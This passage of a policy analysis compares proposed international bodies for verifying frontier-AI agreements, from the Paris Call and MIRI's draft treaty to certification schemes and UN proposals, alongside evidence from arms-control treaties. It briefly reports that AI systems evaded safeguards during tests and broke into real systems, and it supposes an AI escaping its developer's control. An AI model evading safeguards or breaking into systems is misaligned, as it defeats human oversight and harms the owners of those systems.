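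### The Paris Call and its different duties

Four weeks after the UK regained access, a group of governments, companies and civil-society organisations gave the network a role in a political declaration. They signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris and by video. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories at launch:

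- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

The declaration remains open to others, but it is not entirely clear who has joined since. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted six countries that evening. The three extra governments may have signed late. No others appear to have joined by the end of November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

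Only two of the network's ten members, Canada and France, originally signed the declaration, or four if the Dutch list is right. Finland and the Netherlands take part in the network only through the European Union. The declaration therefore gives NAAIMES a role that most of its members had not endorsed. They would probably not object, since the role is to make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.

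The signatories accept different duties. The last column of this table is a reading of the text, not part of it.

| Group | Main duties | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks; support independent evaluation; be able to shut models down, even during training | They support evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
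| Governments | Recognise the need for clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage; offer whistleblowers a safe channel; oversee safety through national authorities | No deadline for changing any law |
| Independent evaluators | Provide credible and competent evaluation | The text does not say who decides which evaluators qualify |

The signatories also agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to create a public repository that could hold testing tools and stress test results. They promise only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing information about serious incidents would help.

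In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version, which may just be an earlier draft, omits "verification". The omission changes little in practice, because the Dutch text does not explain how verification would work.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks force. Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk, and Diario Huarpe that it has no sanctions or binding deadlines. No signatory seems to have answered CeSIA directly. One possible answer is that developers promise in the declaration to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so any force would come from national law. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could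 take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the UK institute's expertise and wants to make AI a priority of the G20, a forum of large economies, when the UK chairs it in 2027.

CeSIA is right about the declaration as it stands. If the White House again asked developers to withhold models from the UK, a developer that complied could argue that it was following "existing practices and arrangements" and had broken no promise. National law will not help much in the United States, where the largest developers are, because the American government has not signed. But the common format and the public repository could be useful even without sanctions. If several institutes publish results for the same model in the same format, governments outside the network can see where the institutes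 disagree.

### Permanent, rotating and observer members

If more governments want to take part, the network will have to decide what they can do. Adan and colleagues propose three levels of membership. Core members, which would be countries with an established institute, would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is less developed, would join working groups and see some of the material but not vote. Observers could include other governments, companies, universities and international organisations, and would contribute to particular projects.

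The proposal also includes a small secretariat. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the United States and the UK in 2024, would have permanent places, and one to three more places would rotate among the other core members. If terms lasted a year, each of the other eight founding members would serve once every eight years with one rotating place, or about once every three years with three.

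Permanent places in the secretariat would give the network some continuity. They would matter much less than permanent seats on a council that judges compliance, because the secretariat would only coordinate. But the choice of countries now looks poor. Singapore led or helped to lead all three exercises, while the United States took part in only the first. If the network had given the United States a permanent place in 2024, one of its organisers would have missed the next two exercises. It would be better to give the places to the institutes that had done the most joint work over the previous two years. Appointing a coordinator for a single year, as happened with the UK, is simpler, but a new coordinator every year would spend part of that year learning the job.

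Levels of membership make it easier to protect secrets. An institute could share the details of a biological-weapons test with a few well-protected partners and the general method with everyone. However, Adan and colleagues warn that formal levels may offend countries that expected a higher one. Kenya, for example, is an equal founding member, but a strict test of institutional strength might make it an associate without a vote, even though it supplied language skills and fraud tasks that richer members lacked. The network could avoid this by basing access to secrets on each member's security and letting every member vote on ordinary matters. It could also create a joint fund, as Adan and colleagues suggest, for members that cannot afford to take part.

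Companies would make fairly good observers. They know more than most governments about testing their own models, and they could help write methods without voting on the network's priorities. Adan and colleagues propose admitting them only to selected working groups, and suggest that the network could require them to meet their existing safety commitments before joining. These limits would reduce the risk that companies shape the tests they later have to pass, but the network should also publish what each company proposed.

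China's role is harder to decide. Adan and colleagues suggest making it an associate member or giving observer status to particular Chinese organisations, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which developed a widely used evaluation platform. Observer status would be enough for joint measurement, but not if the institutes later gained powers under a treaty, because China would be unlikely to open its data centres to a body in which it had no vote. For now, the members could invite a Chinese laboratory to repeat the second exercise, whose models and prompts are already public.

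## Proposed AI bodies compared: members, tasks and judges

Most proposals for an AI verification body would impose measures such as limits on training or compulsory access to models. They differ most over who would decide that a state had broken the rules. Repeating published tests would require much less of states. A Chinese laboratory could repeat one without China having to open a data centre to anyone.

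To compare the proposed bodies, suppose an American company secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025. The training takes about ten weeks on 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Chinese intelligence notices the data centre's power use and suspects a breach. China needs somebody to examine the data centre and somebody to decide what the evidence means.

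### A core of two powers

Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body. The technical body would coordinate inspections, keep a register of chips and propose changes to the rules. The Council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Any state could join the agreement, but the draft does not specify which other states might join the Council.

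The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave those below 10²² unrestricted. For runs in between, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. To make these rules enforceable, the agreement would require owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility within 120 days.

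These rules would give the two powers a great deal of control over other countries' research. A French company that wanted to use 10²³ operations, about three days' work for 1,000 H100s, would need the consent of both inspectors. The draft allows exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, but the two powers could veto those as well.

MIRI's team proposes such a small Council mainly because the United States and China lead frontier AI, so no agreement would work without them, and because two governments can change the rules faster than 150 can. Speed matters because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. At the historical rate the team cites, threefold a year, developers would need 1/81 as much after four years. To have the same effect as today, the ban would then have to start at about 1.2 × 10²², close to the draft's monitoring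 threshold.

The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips. The team admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that the ban would be practical because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. This might detect a large secret project, but the team concedes that a few people with ordinary computers could be much harder to find.

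In the invented case, the company's training run is five times the limit. China would complain to the American government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation was unconvincing, China could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, and the inspectors would get access within 24 hours of approval. But the Council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States could block the inspection. It could also block any finding against itself.

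MIRI's draft is meant to solve this by ensuring that neither power depends on the Council. Each would check the other with its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both everything it collected. A member with credible evidence could also use the agreement's escalating measures, from sanctions to attacks on AI hardware, without a formal finding.

This resembles the test-ban system, in which each state judges the evidence for itself. However, only two states would be sure of receiving all the evidence, and the possible responses are much more dangerous. If sanctions failed, China might have to choose between tolerating the secret training run and attacking an American data centre. Letting either power start an inspection without the other's agreement would be safer. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which should prevent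 most abuse of such a right.

Neither government is close to accepting this treaty. The team acknowledged in 2025 that the two governments were not worried enough about superintelligence, and suggested starting with smaller steps to build confidence and share information. The incident channel and dialogue that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 could become such a step. They involve the same two countries as the proposed Council, but have no inspectors and no agreed limit on training. China could use the channel to ask about the suspicious data centre, but it would have no way to check the answer.

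An incident channel also suits accidents better than deliberate breaches. Each government has a reason to warn the other about an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, because silence might make the damage look like an attack. A government hiding a training run has a strong reason not to use the channel. The two powers could still use it to practise, for example by exchanging lists of their largest data centres and asking each other questions about them.

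### Institutes that could pause a model

A second design, proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), is a treaty that would regulate models above a compute threshold and give the technical decisions to national AI institutes. The institutes would set the threshold, examine models during training, and decide whether the risk was acceptable. Accredited private firms could audit a developer's security and management, since those audits depend less on secret information and already exist in other dangerous industries. Cloud companies would have to report how much computing power their customers used.

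The proposal builds on existing organisations that have tested AI models. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to convince the institutes that a model's risk was acceptable. Under the opposite rule, a developer could continue until somebody proved that the model was dangerous, and proving that might take longer than training the model.

The paper is less clear about who could stop a training run. Its summary gives the network of institutes the authority to pause development, but its detailed recommendations make governments responsible for enforcing a pause. The second version is more realistic, since an institute has no police. But a government could then ignore the institutes' decision, and the paper does not explain what the other members would do if that happened.

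In the invented case, the American institute would probably have to examine the American model. Scholefield and colleagues accept that institutes may get the deepest access only to models from their own country, so the institutes would have to recognise one another's results. China would therefore rely on an American agency's judgement of an American company. The White House's request in September 2026 to keep new models from the British institute shows how easily a government can interfere even with an ally's institute.

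China's representation is also uncertain. The paper cites research that found no official national institute in China in 2024, but five organisations that together did similar work. The treaty would have to specify whether they shared one vote, and what would happen when the American and Chinese institutes disagreed about a model. Letting either side order a pause would be cautious, but each country might use that power to delay the other's companies. If both had to agree, either could block a pause to protect its own companies.

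A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to prove a model safe. The British institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify that a model is safe. Read literally, the treaty might therefore pause every model above the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that developers could present a safety case that combines test results with other evidence, such as their plans for responding to an accident. This would be more informative than a single test, but the institutes would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. That decision is political as well as scientific, so governments should probably set the acceptable risk before asking the institutes to apply it.

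The threshold at which regulation starts matters nearly as much. In the earlier proposals that the paper reviews, it ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. With the lowest threshold, the institutes would have to examine models that a small research group could train, while with the highest, the company in the invented case would not need permission. The paper leaves the institutes to set the threshold.

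Some earlier proposals would let a joint international laboratory train models above the limit. Scholefield and colleagues reject such an exemption. Rejecting it avoids a conflict of interest, because the laboratory's member states would be judging their own project. It also removes a possible reward for joining, since a state that gave up its own frontier research would get no share in a common one. Scholefield and colleagues instead see sharing the benefits of AI and offering better trading terms as the most promising incentives.

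The institutes have not moved towards this role since the paper appeared. They could still do the technical work under a treaty, but somebody else would probably have to order the pause.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Aviation offers a way to regulate companies through their governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether states supervise their airlines properly. Other states can refuse flights from a country whose supervision falls short, but ICAO does not ground aircraft itself.

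*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying this system to AI. Each country would license its own developers and large data centres, and an International AI Organization would certify that the country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. In one version, a licence would be compulsory for models that used more than 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI's draft sets its main limit at the same number of operations, but developers would have to stop at that limit rather than apply to their government for a licence.

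Under this proposal, certified members would refuse to import products that involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Ideally, these restrictions would also be a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would not have to find the courage for it each time. The proposal cites a 2022 study which found that treaties linked to trade were more likely than others to achieve their aims.

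The design also protects secrets, because international staff would examine laws and regulators, and only the home government would need to see inside the companies. Small states that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them. Monitoring by the organisation might also produce more credible results. When Hans Blix ran the IAEA, he compared its work to a lift inspection company's, and doubted that people would be equally reassured to hear that "the owner of the house has inspected it".

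Blix's comparison is also a good argument against the main design, since the United States and China would each be inspecting themselves. In the invented case, the organisation would check whether American law required a licence and whether the regulator enforced it, without visiting the data centre. If the company had deceived an honest regulator, the United States could punish the company and keep its certificate. If the regulator had deliberately ignored the violation, the auditors might find nothing wrong on paper, and China would have little reason to trust them. Under the proposal, advanced states could also run their own checks on other countries, as the American aviation authority does alongside ICAO's audits.

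The threat of losing trade would also be weakest against the states that matter most. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, and many foreign companies depend on American models. A member that stopped importing all products made using those models might hurt its own economy more than the American one. Trager and colleagues warn that if an important market left, others could follow until the system collapsed. Certification would work much better on a medium-sized country that hosts rented data centres and needs foreign chips.

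Importers would also have to know which products involved AI from an uncertified country. Wood can carry a certificate from the forest to the shop, but a product designed with an AI model may show no trace of it. Customs officers could check a shipment of chips much more easily, so export limits would probably be more useful than import limits. According to the paper, export controls would have to adapt to software.

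Military and intelligence projects would be exempt. The authors wanted to start with civilian AI because most frontier development was private and arms control would take longer. But in the invented case, the American government could exempt the company by saying that it was working for the military. Two of the authors, Robert Trager and Ben Harack, later studied how rival states could check each other directly, including through a neutral data centre. Their 2025 work fills part of the gap, but these checks would need far more access than certification.

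The paper leaves open whether the organisation should belong to the UN. It says the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear material. It proposes a board with technical experts, civil society, and advanced and less advanced states, and suggests reserving seats for the states that lead in AI, as the IAEA does for leaders in nuclear technology.

### Several bodies or one

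An organisation that writes scientific reports needs different members from one that inspects data centres. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, therefore describe four separate bodies:

- a commission to establish what scientists agree on about AI's benefits and risks
- a governance organisation to set safety standards, help states to apply them and possibly monitor compliance
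- a partnership of governments and companies to give poorer countries access to advanced AI
- a research project to make AI safer

Each of the four proposed bodies has its own risks. Politics could distort the commission's reports, and the governance organisation might fall behind the technology or fail to attract members. The partnership could spread tools that also have dangerous uses. The safety project might take good researchers away from the companies where they could do most to prevent accidents, or it might fail to get access to the best models.

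Only the governance organisation could respond to the invented case, and only if states gave it the power to monitor. The authors, who included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, thought in 2023 that adequate monitoring between major rivals would be very difficult. They expected standards and help with applying them to come first. Nobody has since created a body that inspects frontier developers, but the UN's new panel of experts closely resembles the proposed scientific commission.

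Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts many overlapping bodies, none of them in charge of the rest. Climate policy already works like this, with treaties, scientific panels, development banks and groups of cities each doing part of the work. The paper argues that AI raises too many different problems for one organisation to handle, and that the right members vary with the problem. Informal groups can also start work without waiting years for a treaty.

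The danger is that nobody takes responsibility. In the invented case, the United States might refer the complaint to a friendly standards body while China took it to the UN. The Carnegie Endowment recognises that governments may look for a sympathetic forum or create a rival one, and that gaps may appear between the bodies. It recommends agreeing on common principles early and including rival countries where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to its AI summit in 2023. Common principles would help, but they would not settle which body should handle a complaint. A treaty could settle this by naming one body for each kind of case.

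Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the general arguments in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single body can have more political weight and avoid duplicated work. It is also easier for small states, which cannot send experts to a dozen meetings. But it may adapt slowly and may have to weaken its rules to attract every state. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be useful, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having several.

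The case for a single verification body is strongest for collecting evidence. If one organisation tracked chips and another monitored power use, each might find a small discrepancy that it could explain away, even though the two together might reveal a secret training run. Several organisations can write scientific reports and help poorer countries without this problem, and competing reports may even be useful when experts disagree. One office should therefore collect the evidence on compliance, even if different groups of states set standards or share technology.

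### Calls for a UN institution

OpenAI's leaders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence" in 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment thought the search for a single institution had faded, but it has since resumed.

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They also ask UN members to consider creating an institution that would write common standards, help to verify compliance, and convene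 governments whenever a model reached an agreed level of ability.

The signatories' main reason for the call is that AI systems have recently evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real systems, including Hugging Face's. The signatories do not ask anyone to stop or slow research, which makes the call much easier to sign than MIRI's treaty. That treaty would forbid developers from repeating the training of many existing models.

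A threshold based on capabilities would be closer to what governments fear than one based on compute, since a small model that can design a biological weapon is more dangerous than a large one that cannot. But somebody has to train and test a model before anyone knows that it has crossed the threshold. In the invented case, the institution would have no reason to meet until the company revealed its model or the model caused damage. MIRI's team would also prefer to limit capabilities, but chose compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The institution could use compute to decide which models to test and their capabilities to decide what to do next.

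The list of signatories is broad but leaves out the United States, China, Britain and France. Even if every country except the United States and China signed, the signatories would hold at most 18% of global AI compute. Stubb says both powers will eventually find common safeguards to be in their interest. He told Politico, according to the Romanian news site DCNews, that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN but wanted to keep other options open, so that nobody rejected the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre also hopes that the G7 and the G20 will take up the idea, because smaller groups can be more focused. The G20 seems the better choice, since China belongs to it but not to the G7.

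Whichever organization hosts it, an AI body would have to inspect the most powerful countries themselves, which weakens the comparison with the IAEA. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, and the states with the largest arsenals had a common interest in stopping others from building them. Trager and colleagues still see some common interests among the great powers, such as preventing a global catastrophe and keeping dangerous models away from small groups that could threaten those powers. A UN institution might therefore begin with stolen or openly published models, where the United States and China have less to hide from each other.

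Guterres welcomed the call. At Bridgetown in November he asked for a framework within a year, and he also left the design to states. The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027, falls halfway through that year. Governments can compare designs there, but the Dialogue cannot create an inspectorate or bind the United States and China. That would require a treaty, or at least an agreement between the states that would have to open their data centres to inspectors.

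### What Washington and Beijing want from the UN

The American government objects to UN control of AI, as its UN votes show, but it has been more willing to talk to China directly. It has half the say in a bilateral dialogue and would have one of 193 votes in an assembly of states.

China is friendlier to the UN and voted for both the scientific panel and Russia's draft resolution. But a government can support UN discussions without agreeing to let inspectors into its data centres. China did not sign the Stubb–Støre call, which mentions verification.

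China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025 in Shanghai, its likely headquarters. As first proposed, it would encourage cooperation between countries and help developing ones benefit from AI. This work could attract many members, particularly those that cannot afford American technology, but it would not show them whether anyone was breaking a limit on training. The United States would also be unlikely to accept inspections from a body that China had founded and hosted.

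Some of the disagreement may be about what "UN body" means. The IAEA belongs to the UN system, but it has its own statute, members and budget. The General Assembly cannot order IAEA inspectors into a country, and the United States has a seat on the agency's Board. An AI agency with similar independence would address part of the American objection, but the other members of its board could still outvote the United States.

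### The designs side by side

The table compares the designs as their authors or sponsors described them. Governments would have to negotiate any detail marked "not stated".

| Design | Members | Who does the technical work | Who judges | What outsiders face | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's two-power core | The United States and China in charge; all states invited | A technical body, with American and Chinese agencies working in parallel | The two powers together, or each alone | No access to advanced chips; sanctions; force as a last resort | A council member can refuse an inspection |
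| US–China channel and dialogue | The United States and China | Each government | Each government | Nothing | There is no limit to verify |
| Institutes that can pause models | States, including the United States and China | National institutes and accredited private auditors | Institutes judge the risk; governments enforce a pause | Possibly worse trade terms | How institutes settle disagreements |
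| Certified countries | Any state that meets the standard | National regulators, audited by an international organisation | The organisation grants certificates | Limits on imports and exports | Military projects are exempt |
| Several bodies | Different for each body | Divided by function | Not stated | Different for each body | Who handles a disputed case |
| Stubb–Støre institution | Potentially all UN members | Independent evaluators and a new institution | Not stated | Not stated | Thresholds, powers and votes |
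| WAICO, as first proposed | Potentially all states | No verification work | Nobody | Nothing | Verification itself |

The broadest proposals give the least detail about who would judge a breach. This probably helps them attract signatures, because a government can support "verification" without knowing whether its rivals could vote to find it in breach. MIRI's draft specifies who would judge, but no government backs it. A sponsor who wants both support and a working body will eventually have to raise the question, preferably before members commit to different answers.

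Two of the designs could also be combined to offset each other's weaknesses. The United States and China could inspect each other directly, as in MIRI's draft, while an international organisation certified everyone else, as Trager and colleagues propose. The French company would then apply for permission to a French regulator instead of to an American and a Chinese inspector. The two powers would not have to trust each other's regulators, and the threat of losing trade would fall on countries more likely to respond to it.

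Other states could fairly complain that, under this arrangement, the two strongest countries would answer only to each other. They might tolerate it if the organisation's own staff accompanied the American and Chinese inspectors and told all members whether each visit had gone ahead. The staff would not need to reveal what anyone saw inside. In the invented case, the rest of the world would at least know that China had asked to visit the data centre and whether the United States had let Chinese inspectors in.

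## Judging success by breadth, by division of tasks, or by results

A verification body can make every visit its treaty allows and still miss an important breach. Other states could know that Chinese inspectors had entered an American data centre without knowing whether those inspectors could have recognised a secret training run. Comparing designs requires defining what a successful body would achieve, then finding something to measure in its early years.

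### What success would mean

A verification body succeeds if it finds breaches in time to act on them, rarely accuses innocent states, persuades members to accept its findings, and deters most states from cheating.

How quickly a verification body must act depends on the breach. The IAEA bases its detection goals on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within about a year. The secret training run in the earlier example took ten weeks, so a finding in week six might have stopped it. In Iran's case, almost 15 months passed between the IAEA Board's finding of June 2025 and its report to the Security Council in September 2026. After a delay that long, the company in the example would have been using its model for about a year.

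False alarms do more damage than their rate suggests, because most states comply most of the time. Suppose a body has 100 members, two of which are cheating. If it catches 80% of cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of honest states, it will make on average 1.6 correct accusations and 4.9 false ones. The share of accusations that are correct is

1.6 / (1.6 + 4.9) ≈ 0.25

Members would soon ignore a body whose accusations were wrong three times out of four. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the share of correct accusations to 77%, even if the body caught no more cheats.

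Acceptance matters partly because deterrence depends on it. Suppose a state gains G from a breach that nobody establishes and loses L from one that the body does establish, which happens with probability d. Cheating pays if

(1 − d) × G > d × L, or d < G / (G + L)

If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold is one third. The hypothetical body that established 32% of breaches would fail to deter this state, and the one that established 36% would succeed. If enough members ignored the finding to reduce the loss to the size of the gain, the threshold would rise to 50%. A government that expects a decisive lead from AI is much harder to deter. If its gain were five times the loss, the body would have to establish more than 83% of breaches.

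### Why the results come late

A period without findings can mean that a verification body deters all breaches or that it misses them. Suppose states attempt one breach every five years on average. A body that confirms 80% of breaches has a 45% chance of making no findings in its first five years, and a body that confirms only 30% has a 74% chance. Five years without a finding would therefore be weak evidence for either explanation.

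Practice violations give quicker but not very precise results. If inspectors score 27 out of 30, as in the earlier example, their true success rate on violations of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. Real cheats may also be more inventive than the people who set the exercise.

Governments have to decide whether to join and pay for a verification body long before better evidence of its results is available. Until then, they can count its members, since that list is public from the first day, or read the treaty to see who has been given which tasks. Both are reasonable to consider, but it is a mistake to treat them as results.

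### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

Bernauer and colleagues tested whether demanding treaties deter states from ratifying them. They read the texts of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols and recorded which features each one had. They counted how many states had ratified each by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. The counts ranged from 1 to 180.

| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
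|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| A way to settle disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Specific promises seem to discourage some states from ratifying, but promises to monitor compliance don't seem to. This is mildly encouraging for an AI body, but the monitoring result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 22% fall in ratifications to a 43% rise.

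The researchers also admit that many of the monitoring clauses may be nominal, because they recorded whether a treaty provided for monitoring but could not tell how strict it was in practice. The hardest problems may never have produced a treaty, and negotiators who wanted many members may have weakened the terms in advance. Either would make monitoring appear to deter countries from joining less than it does. Few environmental treaties would let a rival's officials examine a country's most valuable technology, so AI is probably a harder case than most of the 211 treaties.

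The secretariat result is surprising, since small states should welcome a secretariat's help. Bernauer and colleagues suspect that treaties with their own secretariat are more ambitious. The effect is also no longer statistically significant when they exclude the protocols, which leaves 143 treaties.

The effect of assistance is the finding that most undermines judging a body by its membership. Treaties that promised help to developing countries attracted about seven and a half times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties without it. A long list of members may therefore show that a treaty offers something useful, but it is no evidence that anyone is checking compliance. The study examined who joined the treaties but did not measure whether pollution fell afterwards.

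### What makes an organisation perform well?

The political scientist Ranjit Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), studied performance directly. He used five donor governments' ratings of 53 international organisations and surveyed officials at all 53. An organisation performed well if it achieved its aims, did so at reasonable cost, and responded to a wide range of stakeholders.

The number of members does not explain the differences in performance among international organisations. The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) both include almost every state, work on food security and have about 4,000 staff. In a comparison of 50 organisations, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average rating and the FAO the fifth-lowest. The high performers also included the Private Infrastructure Development Group, which has nine member states and fewer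 than 50 staff.

Lall argues that the main threat to an international organisation's performance is interference by member states. Before an organisation exists, governments want it to be strong because they expect to gain from its work. Once it is running, each government is tempted to use it for its own interests. Organisations perform better when their officials can set the agenda, no single state can veto decisions, and some of their funding comes from sources other than member states. Lall's argument contradicts an older view that the main danger is officials who pursue their own goals.

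However, a body has to be independent in practice. The FAO is much less independent than it appears from its constitution, under which its head is supposed to propose programmes and its governing bodies can take most decisions by majority vote. In reality, committees of government delegates write the main proposals, and almost every decision needs consensus.

Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, repeated the analysis with 54 institutions and more years of ratings. In one typical version, the estimated effect of actual independence on the average rating was 0.70 on his scale (standard error 0.11). The estimated effect of independence under the formal rules was 0.02 (standard error 0.06), which is indistinguishable from zero. This is the best statistical evidence that an institution's formal structure is a poor guide to its performance.

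Lall's study is only indirect evidence about verification. Most of the organisations deliver aid or work on problems such as health and education, where members seldom have a strong reason to sabotage the work, whereas inspected states often do. Independence may also result from success as well as cause it, because governments are more willing to leave a competent organisation alone. Lall accepts that this happens and tries to separate the two effects statistically, but a sample of about 50 organisations is too small to do so with much confidence.

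In the later study, officials seem to gain independence from tasks that governments find hard to supervise, such as designing programmes, running operations and allocating money. Monitoring compliance does not have this effect, and its estimated effect on independence was negative in every robustness check, though never statistically significant. The designers of an AI body should therefore not expect inspectors to become independent just by doing their job. Inspectors would need other protection, such as secure funding or partners that would object to interference.

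### Do voting rules help?

Thomas Sommerer and his co-authors studied a narrower kind of performance, the yearly growth in an organisation's output of decisions, across 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. Majority voting increased output on its own. Handing work to permanent officials did so when outsiders, such as companies and campaign groups, had more access to the organisation.

The finding about majority voting is relevant to a council that has to judge compliance, because if one state can block a decision, the council may never decide the cases that matter most. But Sommerer and his co-authors counted decisions without assessing whether they were right, so a council that quickly condemned ten innocent states would do well on their measure. The study is useful evidence about speed, but not about accuracy.

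None of these studies compares broad membership with a division of tasks in verification bodies, and a clean comparison would be difficult. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) proposes that states delegate work to international staff because cooperation takes more time and effort in larger and broader organisations. If so, broad membership itself leads to more delegated tasks, and a researcher who found that bodies with one of these features did well might be seeing an effect of the other.

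### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, has more than 180 members and no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

The Soviet Union helped to create the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected a breach, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no international inspectors had the right to investigate. As Wasil and colleagues recount, it took defectors to expose the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. More than 100 states had joined the convention by then, but the added members had not made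 it any easier to prove what had happened at Sverdlovsk.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is about as broad, but it assigns inspections, laboratory analysis and judgement to particular organs. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. It had less success with what states hid. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the OPCW's own investigators later blamed Syrian forces for further attacks.

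Nearly every state belongs to both conventions, so this comparison favours the division of tasks. It is not a fair test, though, because chemical stockpiles fill warehouses, while a biological weapons programme can regrow its stock from a small vial and use much the same equipment as a vaccine factory. An inspectorate with the OPCW's budget might have caught fewer biological weapons than chemical ones. Frontier AI resembles both, since training compute is bulky like a chemical stockpile, but the finished model is as easy to copy as anthrax is to grow.

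### New START

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The two countries held about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear weapons, though the treaty did not cover shorter-range weapons or those in storage. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they made 328 between 2011 and 2020. Both also used satellites, exchanged data and sent officials to a joint commission that dealt with disputes.

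For most of a decade, New START was a good example of a small agreement with well-defined tasks. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them. The joint commission last met in October 2021. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance for the first time since the treaty took effect, according to Wasil and colleagues. Russia suspended its participation the next month, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States cancelled Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could inspect the other's sites to check.

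The treaty expired in February 2026. Its text allowed one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021.

The treaty failed because one of its two members stopped cooperating in 2022 and no other state had the right or the equipment to continue the inspections. The inspectors were no less competent than before. The division of tasks indicated how well inspections would work while both governments wanted them, but it was a poor guide to how long that support would last.

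### Iraq before 1991

The IAEA had more than 100 members and a trained inspectorate when it missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Its inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre, usually twice a year, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing uranium enrichment methods in other buildings on the same site and building larger plants elsewhere.

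The agency's broad membership and its division of tasks both looked reassuring until June 1991. The Security Council had given inspectors much wider access after the Gulf War, and that month a team photographed a convoy of lorries carrying enrichment machines away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

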